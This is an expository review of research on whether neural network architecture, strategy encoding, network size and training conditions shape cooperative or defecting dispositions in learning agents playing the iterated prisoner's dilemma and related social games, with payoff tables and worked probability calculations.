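# Does neural network architecture shape the social dispositions that learning agents acquire?

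## Social dispositions, network architecture and how one could affect the other

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the game. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights but not the network's architecture, which consists of its layers, the connections between them, its size and any memory it has.

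Learning agents often develop social behaviours that nobody programmed, such as sharing a resource or fighting over it, returning favours, and settling on signals. The rewards and the other agents each explain part of this, and the architecture may too, since some rules are easier for one kind of network to learn than for another. Separating these contributions is hard, mostly because researchers who change the network tend to change other things as well.

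Unlike a single agent learning in a maze with fixed walls, an agent in a game has co-players (any other agents in the game, partners or rivals) whose policies change while it learns. Its expected reward can therefore rise or fall even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this problem formally under its usual name, non-stationarity. The simplest response is to ignore it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents that treat each other as part of the environment and do not reason about each other's learning. How such agents behave at the end of training depends on their joint history, which can depend on the seed, the random starting point of the run.

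### One game and four strategies

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is its co-player's.

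| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Defecting therefore always earns more in a single round, but if both players defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get by both cooperating. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (2 is better than 1) and fear (0 is better than -1), and the prisoner's dilemma contains both. They also require that steady cooperation beat an even mix of exploiting and being exploited. It does here, since a player earns 2 from two rounds of mutual cooperation and only 1 from one round in each role.

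Repeating the game makes conditional strategies possible. Always defect defects in every round, whatever the co-player does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the co-player's previous move. Grim cooperates until the co-player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after a payoff of 1 or 2, and switches after 0 or -1.

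The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) represents strategies that depend only on the previous round as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. In the table below, "CD" means the agent cooperated and its co-player defected. The last two columns are derived from the payoffs above.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Two copies, after one of them defects by accident | Against always defect |
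|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change: 0 per round | 0 per round |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | They take turns defecting: 0.5 per round on average | -1 once, then 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mutual defection for good: 0 per round | -1 once, then 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation again: 1 per round | -1 and 0 in turn |

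Whether conditional cooperation is worthwhile depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose another round follows each round with probability *p*. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates expects 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). An agent that always defects gets 2 in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one half, and the same threshold holds against an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating. But always defect is a best reply to itself at any value of *p*. Above that threshold, a pair of learners can therefore settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Neither learner gains by changing course alone in either case, so the payoffs do not determine which outcome they reach.

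### What a cooperation rate leaves out

A social disposition is a stable pattern in how an agent treats its co-players, measured over many partners or situations. One example is reciprocity, and another is extortion, in which the agent takes the larger share of the gains while making cooperation the co-player's best reply.

The share of rounds in which an agent cooperates in one game is weak evidence of any such pattern. Tit-for-tat, grim, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation all cooperate in every round when they play each other, so an observer who records 100% cooperation cannot tell which of the four an agent is using. The differences appear only after a player defects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, playing against tit-for-tat does not distinguish between any two strategies that never defect first.

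It is just as easy to mistake a difference in cooperation rates for a difference in disposition. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time with a copy of itself and 1% of the time with always defect. According to the encyclopedia, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran large numbers of tournaments and found that the strategies that did well across them tended to cooperate about as often as the average player around them. A cooperation rate may therefore reflect an agent's partners more than its own disposition. Conditional frequencies, such as how often an agent retaliates after a defection, are more informative.

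In richer games, cooperation is harder to measure because no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues study sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies carried out over many steps. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. The researchers measured how often agents fired the beam or hunted alone, and chose cut-off points for classifying policies because cooperativeness comes in degrees. When they matched policies from different training conditions against each other, both games yielded prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Yet some changes to the agents made defection more common in one game and less common in the other, a difference that could not have been predicted from the payoff table alone.

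### Four kinds of network

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Leibo and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each action. The network keeps no memory between steps, so the past can affect the action only if it is part of the input. Given enough units, a network like this can approximate any ordinary function, but it has no built-in assumption about how its inputs relate, so it initially treats two neighbouring squares of a map no differently from two distant ones.

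A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image or grid. A three-by-three filter has nine weights and a constant, however large the grid, and it responds to an apple in the corner the same way it responds to one in the middle. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) presents this as the standard example of a hard constraint, in which most of a feedforward network's connections are removed and the rest are forced to share weights.

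Recurrent networks carry a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the new observation and the previous hidden state. Two common versions, the LSTM and the simpler GRU, add gates that control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. Weis and colleagues trained a GRU that played games of 100 rounds and had to fit whatever it retained about the first 99 into a hidden state of 128 numbers.

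Attention works by lookup instead. The network computes a key and a value for each item in its input, such as a past round, and a query for the current decision. The weight on item *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the item's key and *d* is the length of these vectors. The network then averages the values using those weights. This gives it direct access in round 90 to a defection in round 3, without carrying that information through dozens of updates to a hidden state. Attention does not itself account for order, so the input must also mark each item's position. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stack layers of attention and feedforward units.

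### Architecture and what changes along with it

If a study found that agents with attention cooperate more than agents with recurrence, the result could be due to attention or to differences in the agents' learning algorithm, partners, input or scale. One would want to check that the two groups matched on these other factors before crediting attention.

The learning algorithm can change agents' social dispositions even when the architecture stays the same. Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent around the same GRU design. One used a standard method that adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward, and the other learned to predict the whole course of a game and used simulated continuations to choose its actions. When the researchers paired agents that had learned to extort with each other, the predictive agents moved to cooperation. The standard agents also moved towards cooperation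 at first, but on some seeds they fell back into mutual defection. Smaller training settings also affect behaviour. In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, while agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

Starting weights can affect comparisons between network types. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 430 feedforward, convolutional, LSTM and transformer models. One task was to learn a rule for sorting pictured objects from five examples. From random starting weights, average accuracy ranged from 63.5% for the feedforward networks to 71.7% for the convolutional ones. The team then used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights that make a new task quick to learn. Average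 accuracy rose to between 82.3% and 85.8%, and the gap between types shrank by more than half. None of the tasks was social, so the result does not carry over directly to social dispositions, but it suggests that a difference between network types under one training regime can shrink considerably under another.

The number of weights is part of a network's architecture, but it also complicates comparisons between architectures. Bencomo and colleagues addressed this by testing 16 variants of each type over comparable ranges of depth, width and weight count. Studies of cooperation often have no reason to do this. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, tried one to three hidden layers of 32 to 128 units and chose among them by performance and compute use. That was sensible for a study of incentives, but it provides no evidence for or against an effect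 of architecture.

### Four routes from architecture to disposition

An architecture could limit which strategies an agent can express and lead it to learn some strategies before others. It could also filter the information about co-players that the agent uses to make decisions, and affect how a learned policy generalizes to new co-players.

The strategies a network can play depend on both its architecture and its input format. A feedforward network that receives only the co-player's last move can play always defect or tit-for-tat, but not grim or win-stay lose-shift, which also depend on the agent's own last move. If that move is added to the input, the network can play all four. It still cannot play gradual tit-for-tat, which punishes repeated defections with longer and longer runs of defection, because that requires a count. A recurrent network could keep the count in its hidden state,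 but a feedforward network could also compute it if it received the whole history as input. An experiment that changes both the architecture and the input format at once therefore cannot show which one mattered.

Most networks in use can express far more strategies than they ever learn. Which ones they learn depends partly on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to find some solutions before others that would earn the same reward. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that every learner needs such a bias to fill the gaps between its training examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay lose-shift all earn 1 per round against one another, so in a population made up of them, reward doesn't favor any of the three. Something else must determine which one an agent learns, and architecture is a candidate. The difficulty of learning each strategy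 can also matter. Leibo and colleagues use it to explain why larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples peacefully, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

The strength of these tendencies seems to vary a great deal with the task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed non-linear functions inside a transformer with ones they had tuned to a particular task, froze these, and retrained the network from scratch. The altered networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. These gains rarely transferred to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered networks did worse than the ordinary transformer. The improvements on ordinary language were small, but they did transfer.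 Only experiments on social games can settle whether such games are more like arithmetic or more like language in this respect.

A third way architecture could affect social dispositions is through the information an agent retains about others. Recurrence compresses a co-player's history and attention selects from it, and either can lose the one round that revealed what sort of co-player it was. More information does not always lead to more cooperation, however. Weis and colleagues found that their agents cooperated when they had to infer from play what sort of co-player they faced, but ended in mutual defection when given that information at the start of the game. The researchers changed the input and not the network, but their result shows that the outcome can depend on what an agent knows about its co-player. An architecture that preserves or discards the same information could plausibly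 have an effect of similar size.

Architecture may also affect how agents treat co-players unlike any they met in training. Suppose two agents learn only with partners that never defect, and both always cooperate. Their training does not determine how either will respond to a first defection, so one might defect from then on while the other forgives. Architecture can influence how a network extrapolates. Teney and colleagues report that a standard transformer trained to copy short sequences failed completely on lengths it had not met, and that a different way of marking positions helped. But all four network types that Bencomo and colleagues tested did badly on problems far from their training. Varied training partners may help more. Weis and colleagues trained agents against randomly drawn strategies, and these agents could then identify a particular fixed strategy and adjust to it within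 a single game. This is in-context learning, in which an agent adapts to the history seen so far without any change to its weights. It requires some access to that history, which the GRU provides but a feedforward network lacks unless its input includes past rounds.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that architecture affects agents' social dispositions more than any other factor does. The plainest statement of this view is in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints* (Ashlock, Kim and Leahy, 2006), which reports that cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90% depending on how evolving players stored their strategies. Someone who holds this view would treat a finding that agents cooperate as evidence about the one design tested, and would want to see a second design tested before drawing general conclusions about the game.

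The rival view is that incentives and partners matter most, and that any network with enough capacity and the right inputs will learn roughly the same dispositions. Weis and colleagues, for example, trained agents that played half their games against each other and half against simple fixed strategies, each with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. These agents learned to cooperate. Without the fixed strategies, agents with the same GRU learned to defect. In Gathering, agents became more aggressive when Leibo and colleagues made apples scarcer or kept a player out of the game for longer after a hit.

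The two camps would predict different results from an experiment that neither of these teams ran. It would keep the mixed partners, payoffs and learning algorithm of Weis and colleagues, but replace the GRU with a transformer of similar size. If architecture matters more than partners and incentives, the new agents could well learn to defect, or to cooperate in a different way. If partners and incentives matter more, the new agents should cooperate too, though training might take more or less time.

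## How a strategy is encoded in evolved prisoner's dilemma players

The main support for the view that architecture matters most comes from experiments that predate deep learning. These experiments evolve strategies instead of having agents adjust weights towards higher reward. An evolutionary algorithm has a population of strategies play one another, copies the higher-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The data structure that holds an agent's strategy, called the strategy encoding, can be a neural network, a table or a short program. The experiments therefore cover much bigger differences than the one between, say, an LSTM and a transformer.

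### Eight encodings, one game

In their 2006 study, Ashlock and colleagues evolved players with eight encodings. *Representation in Evolutionary Computation* (Ashlock, McGuinness and Ashlock, 2012) describes the setup for this line of experiments. Each population had 36 agents, and every pair played 150 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its co-player 0. An agent's average score determined its chance of leaving offspring, and evolution ran for 250 generations. All agents had access to the co-player's last three moves, and some encodings could retain more.

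| Encoding | How it produces a move |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | One fixed move for each of the eight possible sequences of the co-player's last three moves |
| Markov chain | The same table, with a probability of cooperating in each entry |
| Feedforward neural network | The three moves pass through one hidden layer of three units |
| Parse tree | A logical formula over the three moves; one version can also delay a value by a round |
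| Boolean function stack | A graph of 10, 20 or 40 logical operations |
| If-skip-action list | A loop of 30 tests, each with a move attached; the agent plays the move of the first test that comes out true and resumes from the next test in the following round |
| Finite-state machine, direct | 16 internal states; the current state and the co-player's last move determine the next move and state |
| Finite-state machine, cellular | Instructions for building such a machine, with up to 20 states |

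The researchers counted a final population as cooperative if its average payoff was at least 2.8. The estimated probability of that outcome ranged from zero to about 95%, depending on the encoding.

The most informative comparison is between lookup tables and neural networks, because both can express every available strategy. Three past moves can form eight sequences, and a deterministic player needs one response to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Yet lookup tables were among the most cooperative encodings, while neural networks had an estimated probability of cooperation of zero, even in a version whose units had a built-in bias towards cooperation. The difference therefore cannot be explained by a limit on what the networks could express. The two ways of encoding finite-state machines also differed greatly in how often they led to cooperation, and function stacks with 10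 operations cooperated less than those with 20 or 40.

Ashlock and colleagues concluded that the choice of encoding "dominates agent behavior" in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, but their cut-off of 2.8 for average payoff makes the contrast look somewhat sharper than it is. A population that averages 2.7 counts as uncooperative, as does one that averages 1. Two players who take turns exploiting each other also fail the test, although their average of 2.5 is far better than that of mutual defectors. A result of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the players always defect. The cut-off is also stricter for some encodings than others. For the 16-state machines, it corresponds to no defections once play has settled into a repeating cycle. But if two players each defect at random with probability *e*, their average payoff is 3 − *e* − *e*², which stays above 2.8 until *e* reaches about 17%. A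 pair of Markov chains could therefore pass with each defecting in one round out of six. These effects don't account for a gap as large as the one between tables and networks.

### Fingerprints

Checking whether a table and a state machine have evolved the same strategy requires a description that does not depend on the encoding. Ashlock's group uses fingerprints, which record how a strategy scores against a noisy version of a known strategy, the probe. According to the *Fingerprint* page of Axelrod, an open-source Python library for research on the game, the noisy probe cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise plays its normal move. The fingerprint is the strategy's expected score across all values of *x* and *y*.

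Suppose the probe is tit-for-tat and the payoffs are those of Weis and colleagues, with 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent that always defects earns 2*x* per round, because the probe cooperates with it only through noise. An agent that always cooperates earns 1 − 2*y*, because the probe defects only through noise. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, both players end up cooperating in the same share *q* of rounds, where *q* = *x* + (1 − *x* − *y*)*q*, so *q* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). Cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 and a co-player's cooperation raises it by 2, so the agent earns 2*q* − *q* = *q* per round. The other rows below are calculated in the same way.

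| Strategy | Long-run score per round | *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 − 2*y* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tit-for-tat | *x*/(*x* + *y*) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | a longer ratio in *x* and *y* | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Always defect | 2*x* | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grim | 2*x* whenever *y* is above zero | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift score the same at one noise setting but differently at the other, so a fingerprint has to cover the whole range of noise settings. Grim is harder to identify because a probe that sometimes defects will eventually provoke it into defecting for good, after which grim scores the same as always defect. But two copies of grim cooperate with each other forever, so a fingerprint can fail to show a difference that matters a great deal for cooperation.

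*Fingerprinting* (Ashlock and Kim, 2008) discusses shortcomings of the fingerprinting technique and adds four new probes. It also uses the technique to compare evolved state machines, neural networks and lookup tables, and finds that the three encodings sample the space of strategies in radically different ways.

### Why the same strategies can have different odds

A smaller example shows how an encoding can favour some strategies before selection begins. A deterministic rule that reacts to both players' last moves specifies a response to each of four outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. If a lookup table's entries are random, each rule has the same probability, 1/16 or 6.25%.

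The simplest possible network is a single threshold unit. It cooperates when *ua* + *vc* + *b* is above zero, where *a* is the agent's own last move and *c* is its co-player's, each coded as +1 for cooperation and -1 for defection. The weights *u* and *v* and the constant *b* are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. For the unit to play tit-for-tat, the sum must be positive whenever *c* is +1 and negative whenever *c* is -1, for either value of *a*. This gives four inequalities, one for each pair of last moves, which reduce to *v* > |*u*| + |*b*|.

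Independent Gaussian draws of (*u*, *v*, *b*) are equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability of tit-for-tat is the fraction of a sphere's surface where *v* > |*u*| + |*b*|. This condition defines a four-sided cone whose adjacent sides meet at an angle of π − arccos(1/3). The cone's area on a unit sphere is the sum of the four angles minus 2π. Dividing by the sphere's total area of 4π gives 1/2 − arccos(1/3)/π, or about 10.8%.

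Five other rules have the same probability by symmetry, since in each one of the three numbers outweighs the other two. They are always cooperate, always defect, the reverse of tit-for-tat, and the rules that repeat or reverse the agent's own last move. Together the six account for 64.9%. Grim belongs to a group of eight rules that treat one outcome differently from the other three. Changing the signs of the numbers turns any of these eight into any other, so they share the remaining 35.1% equally, at about 4.4% each.

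No choice of weights can produce win-stay lose-shift. The rule cooperates after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, so *u* + *v* + *b* and −*u* − *v* + *b* must both be positive. Adding them shows that *b* must be positive. The rule defects after the two mixed outcomes, so *u* − *v* + *b* and −*u* + *v* + *b* must both be negative, and adding these shows that *b* must be negative. These requirements contradict each other, so the rule is not linearly separable.

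A hidden layer removes this limit, and two hidden units are enough for win-stay lose-shift. But some strategies are still more likely than others. The last column below gives approximate figures for a very wide hidden layer of threshold units, with all weights Gaussian and no constant added at the output.

| Rule | Random table | Single threshold unit | Very wide hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 6.25% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
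| Grim | 6.25% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 6.25% | 0% | 1.6% |

With 36 agents, the chance that none starts with win-stay lose-shift is about 10% for random tables and 57% for the wide network. These numbers do not apply directly to the players in the 2006 study, which reacted to three of the co-player's moves and none of their own, but representation seems to have affected the starting strategies there too. Wendy Ashlock (2007), in *Why Some Representations Are More Cooperative Than Others For Prisoner's Dilemma*, sorted random and evolved players by which of 12 reference strategies their fingerprints most resembled. The random starting populations of tables, state machines and neural networks already differed significantly, and the evolved ones favoured different parts of the strategy space.

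### Starting populations and mutation

Encodings also differ in how mutation works. In a table, flipping one entry turns grim into win-stay lose-shift. In a network, a mutation shifts a weight, which often leaves every move unchanged if the shift is small. Ashlock and colleagues kept mutation and crossover (the mixing of two parents' strategies) as similar as the encodings allowed, and they define a representation as the data structure together with these operators. It's fair to say that representation, defined this way, dominated behaviour, but it would be a mistake to credit the data structure alone.

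*Evolution of Strategies with Different Representation Schemes* (Ishibuchi, Ohyanagi and Nojima, 2011) comes close to isolating the effect of the operators that produce child strategies from their parents. One encoding stored a strategy as three bits: the first move, the response to a defection and the response to cooperation. Another stored the same eight strategies as three numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounded to 0 or 1 before play. Since a random number is as likely to round up as down, both kinds of population should start with the same mix of strategies. But the operators changed bits and numbers differently. Bits passed unchanged from parent to child or flipped, whereas a child's numbers came from a range around its parents' numbers or, after a mutation, from the whole interval.

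The team placed 121 agents on a grid and tried 49 combinations of neighbourhood sizes for choosing opponents and parents, with 1,000 runs of each. Across these combinations, agents whose strategies were encoded as bits earned significantly higher average payoffs than those encoded as rounded numbers. Mutation may be part of the reason. Both encodings had the same nominal mutation rate, but a fresh random number rounds to the old value half the time, so mutations changed the moves of number-encoded agents half as often.

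Ishibuchi and colleagues also tried using the numbers as probabilities of cooperating, which lowered payoffs further and made the agents much more sensitive to whom they played. The bit strategies reached high average payoffs whatever the neighbourhood sizes, so anyone who studied only those would have concluded that the pattern of interaction hardly mattered. The probabilistic strategies reached high average payoffs only when both neighbourhoods were small.

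### Training against a fixed pool of opponents

The agents in all of these experiments evolved against one another. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead trained theirs to score well against a fixed pool of more than 170 strategies from the Axelrod library. Their encodings included lookup tables, tables of probabilities, finite-state machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and hidden Markov models, which are state machines whose moves and changes of state are probabilistic. Despite the title, they trained most encodings with evolutionary algorithms and the tables of probabilities with particle swarm optimization, a related search method.

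The researchers then entered the trained players in a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. They also ran a version in which each move had a 5% chance of flipping. The table shows the highest-ranked player of each type among those trained without noise. "Matches won" is the average number of opponents, out of 175, that the player outscored.

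| Encoding | Rank without noise | Median score per round | Matches won | Rank with noise | Matches won with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 2.956 | 48 | below 15 | – |
| Hidden Markov model | 2 | 2.954 | 41 | 6 | 88 |
| Finite-state machine, 16 states | 3 | 2.953 | 57 | 10 | 103 |
| Table of probabilities | 4 | 2.940 | 41 | below 15 | – |
| Neural network, 5 hidden units | 7 | 2.912 | 43 | 4 | 138 |

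Without noise, trained players took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won a tournament. The top players never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weaker strategies that tried to defect. Harper and colleagues concluded that, without noise, the choice of encoding was not critical to success. Five very different encodings produced similar ways of playing, which suggests that encoding does not dominate behaviour everywhere.

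The encodings differed more under noise. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table indexed by recent moves cannot easily distinguish an accidental move from a deliberate probe, apology or retaliation, while networks and state machines can detect features of play that the table omits. But the encodings also received different inputs. The best table used the co-player's first two moves and both players' last two. The network received all of these plus the round number and running totals of each player's cooperations and defections, inputs that humans had chosen. A table given those totals might have handled noise better.

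The numbers of matches won also suggest that players with similar scores can have different dispositions. In the noisy tournament, the neural network and the hidden Markov model had median scores of 2.410 and 2.392, but the network outscored 138 opponents on average and the hidden Markov model only 88. Grim, which almost never forgives, outscored about 156. The network therefore looks considerably less forgiving than the hidden Markov model, although match wins are only an indirect measure of forgiveness. A network with the same number of hidden units that had trained with noise won only 75 matches but had a higher score, 2.534. Changing the training conditions made a bigger difference here than changing the encoding.

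The training goal also affected how players behaved. When Harper and colleagues selected players for their ability to take over a population rather than for their average score, two of the resulting strategies opened with a "handshake", a sequence of moves that lets copies recognize each other.

This study does not necessarily refute the 2006 one. It measures how good a player each encoding can produce against opponents that never change. Several of those opponents punish defection harshly, which gives every encoding the same reason not to defect first. In a population that evolves against itself, by contrast, the early generations help determine which strategies score well later. If one encoding starts with many unforgiving players and another with few, selection can widen the difference until one population settles into mutual defection and the other into cooperation.

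### Encodings crossed with objectives

*Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Finocchiaro and Mathias, 2020) varied encoding, incentives and training partners. The four encodings were a 64-entry lookup table covering both players' last three moves, an 8-entry table covering only the co-player's, an 8-entry table of probabilities, and a 16-state machine. Each encoding evolved under each of six objectives. For example, some players maximized only their own score, while "selfish" players also minimized the co-player's score and "cooperative" players also maximized the number of rounds of mutual cooperation. Training partners were either 17 standard strategies or the evolving population. These combinations gave 48 types of player.

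The final tournaments scored every player only on its own payoff. The type that did best on average used the 64-entry table, the cooperative objective and training within the evolving population. Cooperative types took six of the top 15 places and came from three of the four encodings, so the benefit of that objective did not depend on a single encoding. Encoding also clearly affected performance, as the two deterministic tables tended to do best, while the state machines did much worse and had more variable results. The choice of training partners made little difference, and adding up to 120 unconditional defectors to the training of the 64-entry tables did not change the results significantly.

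Once moves had a 5% chance of being flipped, the top five types were all either selfish or maximized only their own score. State machines, which had been weak without this noise, now held up better than the other encodings when evolved under the cooperative objective. The effect of an encoding thus depended on both the noise and the objective, so no single ranking of encodings from more to less cooperative would capture it.

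As in the earlier studies, mutation changed some types of player more than others. Finocchiaro and Mathias flipped bits in the deterministic tables, added small random amounts to the probabilities and randomly reassigned states in the state machines, with an average of one change per player. One change affects an eighth of an 8-entry table but only one of a state machine's 65 fields, and shifting a probability slightly changes a player much less than flipping a move. The state machines' lower scores may partly reflect a slower search. Another limitation is that the main outcome was tournament score, which measures how well a player did but not how it treated its co-players.

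### Tables and recurrent networks that learn by reward

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) compares encodings in agents that learn through play instead of evolving. The agents used Q-learning, estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updating the estimates as they played. Some kept their estimates in lookup tables indexed by a limited window of past moves. Others used recurrent networks, which can in theory retain information from any earlier round. Sandholm and Crites also varied how much history the agents received and how long the agents kept trying actions that did not look best.

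Every agent learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, whatever its encoding. All of them had difficulty against another learner, where those with tables, longer history windows and longer exploration did best. The recurrent networks did worse than the tables even though they could represent more. These networks predate the LSTM, so their weakness may come more from how early recurrent networks were trained than from recurrence itself.

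In this study, as in the contrast between the work of Harper's and Ashlock's groups, encoding mattered more when the co-players were also changing. This may be because a fixed co-player gives every learner the same target, while two learners that start with different tendencies also change what the other learns. Finocchiaro and Mathias's results don't support this explanation, because state machines lagged behind tables even after training against fixed strategies. A direct test would give every encoding the same starting strategies and effective mutation rate, then compare the encodings against fixed and adapting co-players.

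## Network size and shared weights

The comparisons so far were between neural networks and tables or state machines. Agents that all use neural networks can still differ in two simpler ways: how many units the network has, and whether each agent has its own network or all share the same weights. Both choices can change how often agents cooperate, but neither consistently raises or lowers cooperation.

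### Two network sizes in Gathering and Wolfpack

Deep-learning work on this question starts with Leibo and colleagues. Each of their agents had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table in Q-learning. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units and received a colour image of 16 by 21 squares. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, hitting the rival earns no reward, but two hits remove the rival for a while and leave all the apples to the shooter. The researchers measured how often agents fired relative to the time both players were in the game. In Wolfpack, they subtracted the average number of wolves present at a capture from two, so a pair that always hunts together scores 0 and a pair that always hunts alone scores 1.

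Leibo and colleagues then compared two network sizes, varying the supply of apples in Gathering and the bonus for joint captures in Wolfpack. Agents with the larger network fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. The two other agent settings they tested each shifted defection in the same direction in both games. Only network size had opposite effects, so agents with larger networks were not consistently more selfish or more cooperative.

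Their explanation is that extra capacity helps an agent learn the harder behaviour, which is the one that requires tracking the other player closely. Shooting a rival and hunting as a pair both require this, while picking apples and hunting alone do not. A small network therefore tends to learn to pick apples peacefully in one game and hunt alone in the other, whatever the payoffs of the alternative.

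If this is right, the size effect has as much to do with competence as with disposition. A wolf that tries to stay near its partner but keeps losing track of it gets the same score as one that ignores its partner. The input image has 1,008 values (16 × 21 squares in three colours), so about 96% of the default network's weights connect the image to the first hidden layer. Extra units therefore mostly add capacity for processing the image, and the larger networks may simply have been better at locating the other player. One way to test this explanation would be to make the harder behaviour easier. If the explanation is correct, widening the beam in Gathering should make small networks nearly as aggressive as large ones.

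Two sizes are also too few to show the shape of the relationship. Aggression might keep rising with size, level off once the network can aim, or fall if larger networks learn to avoid fights that reduce their reward. No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison, so the evidence for opposite effects still comes only from these two games and two sizes.

### When cooperation is hard to carry out or to represent

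*To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* supports part of the capacity explanation. It used simulated robots in a stag hunt, a game in which a player can catch a hare alone or a more valuable stag with a partner. When the robots started from random settings and had to evolve the ability to hunt, a clearly cooperative strategy emerged in only one of 30 runs. In two others, half the prey caught were stags, and in the remaining 27, fewer than a quarter were. In a standard game-theoretic version of the same problem, stag hunting evolved and remained stable in every run. The difficulty of carrying out a behaviour can thus determine whether cooperation appears, although this comparison does not show whether a larger network would have helped.

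A network can also fail because it cannot represent the value of good coordination. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) examined this in one-shot games for teams of six agents. All six received the same reward, so no agent could gain at another's expense. The researchers trained networks with 16 hidden units on 100,000 randomly chosen combinations of actions, then checked which combination had the highest learned value.

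The table compares three of their designs. The first gives each agent a network that estimates the value of only that agent's actions. The second has a network for every pair of agents and adds up the networks' estimates. The third has a single network with a separate output for every combination of the team's actions. The last three columns show the average reward from the combination that each design ranked highest.

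| Game | What earns the most | Best possible | Network per agent | Network per pair | Network for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Splitting evenly between two actions | 3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Platonia | Exactly one agent sending a telegram | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Climb | All six choosing the same risky action | 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Penalty | All six choosing the same one of two risky actions | 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.1 |

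In the dispersion game, an agent that looks only at its own action sees an average team reward of about 2.06 for either action, so its network has no basis for choosing between them. Pairs of agents provide the missing information, because the number of pairs whose members chose differently ranks the outcomes correctly. That number is 9 for an even split, 8 for a four-two split, 5 for a five-one split and 0 when everyone chooses the same action.

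The Platonia result looks like free-riding, even though the agents have identical interests. If the other five act at random, an agent that sends a telegram earns the team its reward only when none of the others sends one, with probability 1/32. If the agent stays idle, the team succeeds when exactly one of the others sends, with probability 5/32. Staying idle looks five times as good, so all six stay idle and the team gets nothing. More hidden units could not fix this for the separate networks, because a network with a constant input and two outputs can store only two numbers. Castellini and colleagues also tried two and three hidden layers and saw no improvement on the problems they considered.

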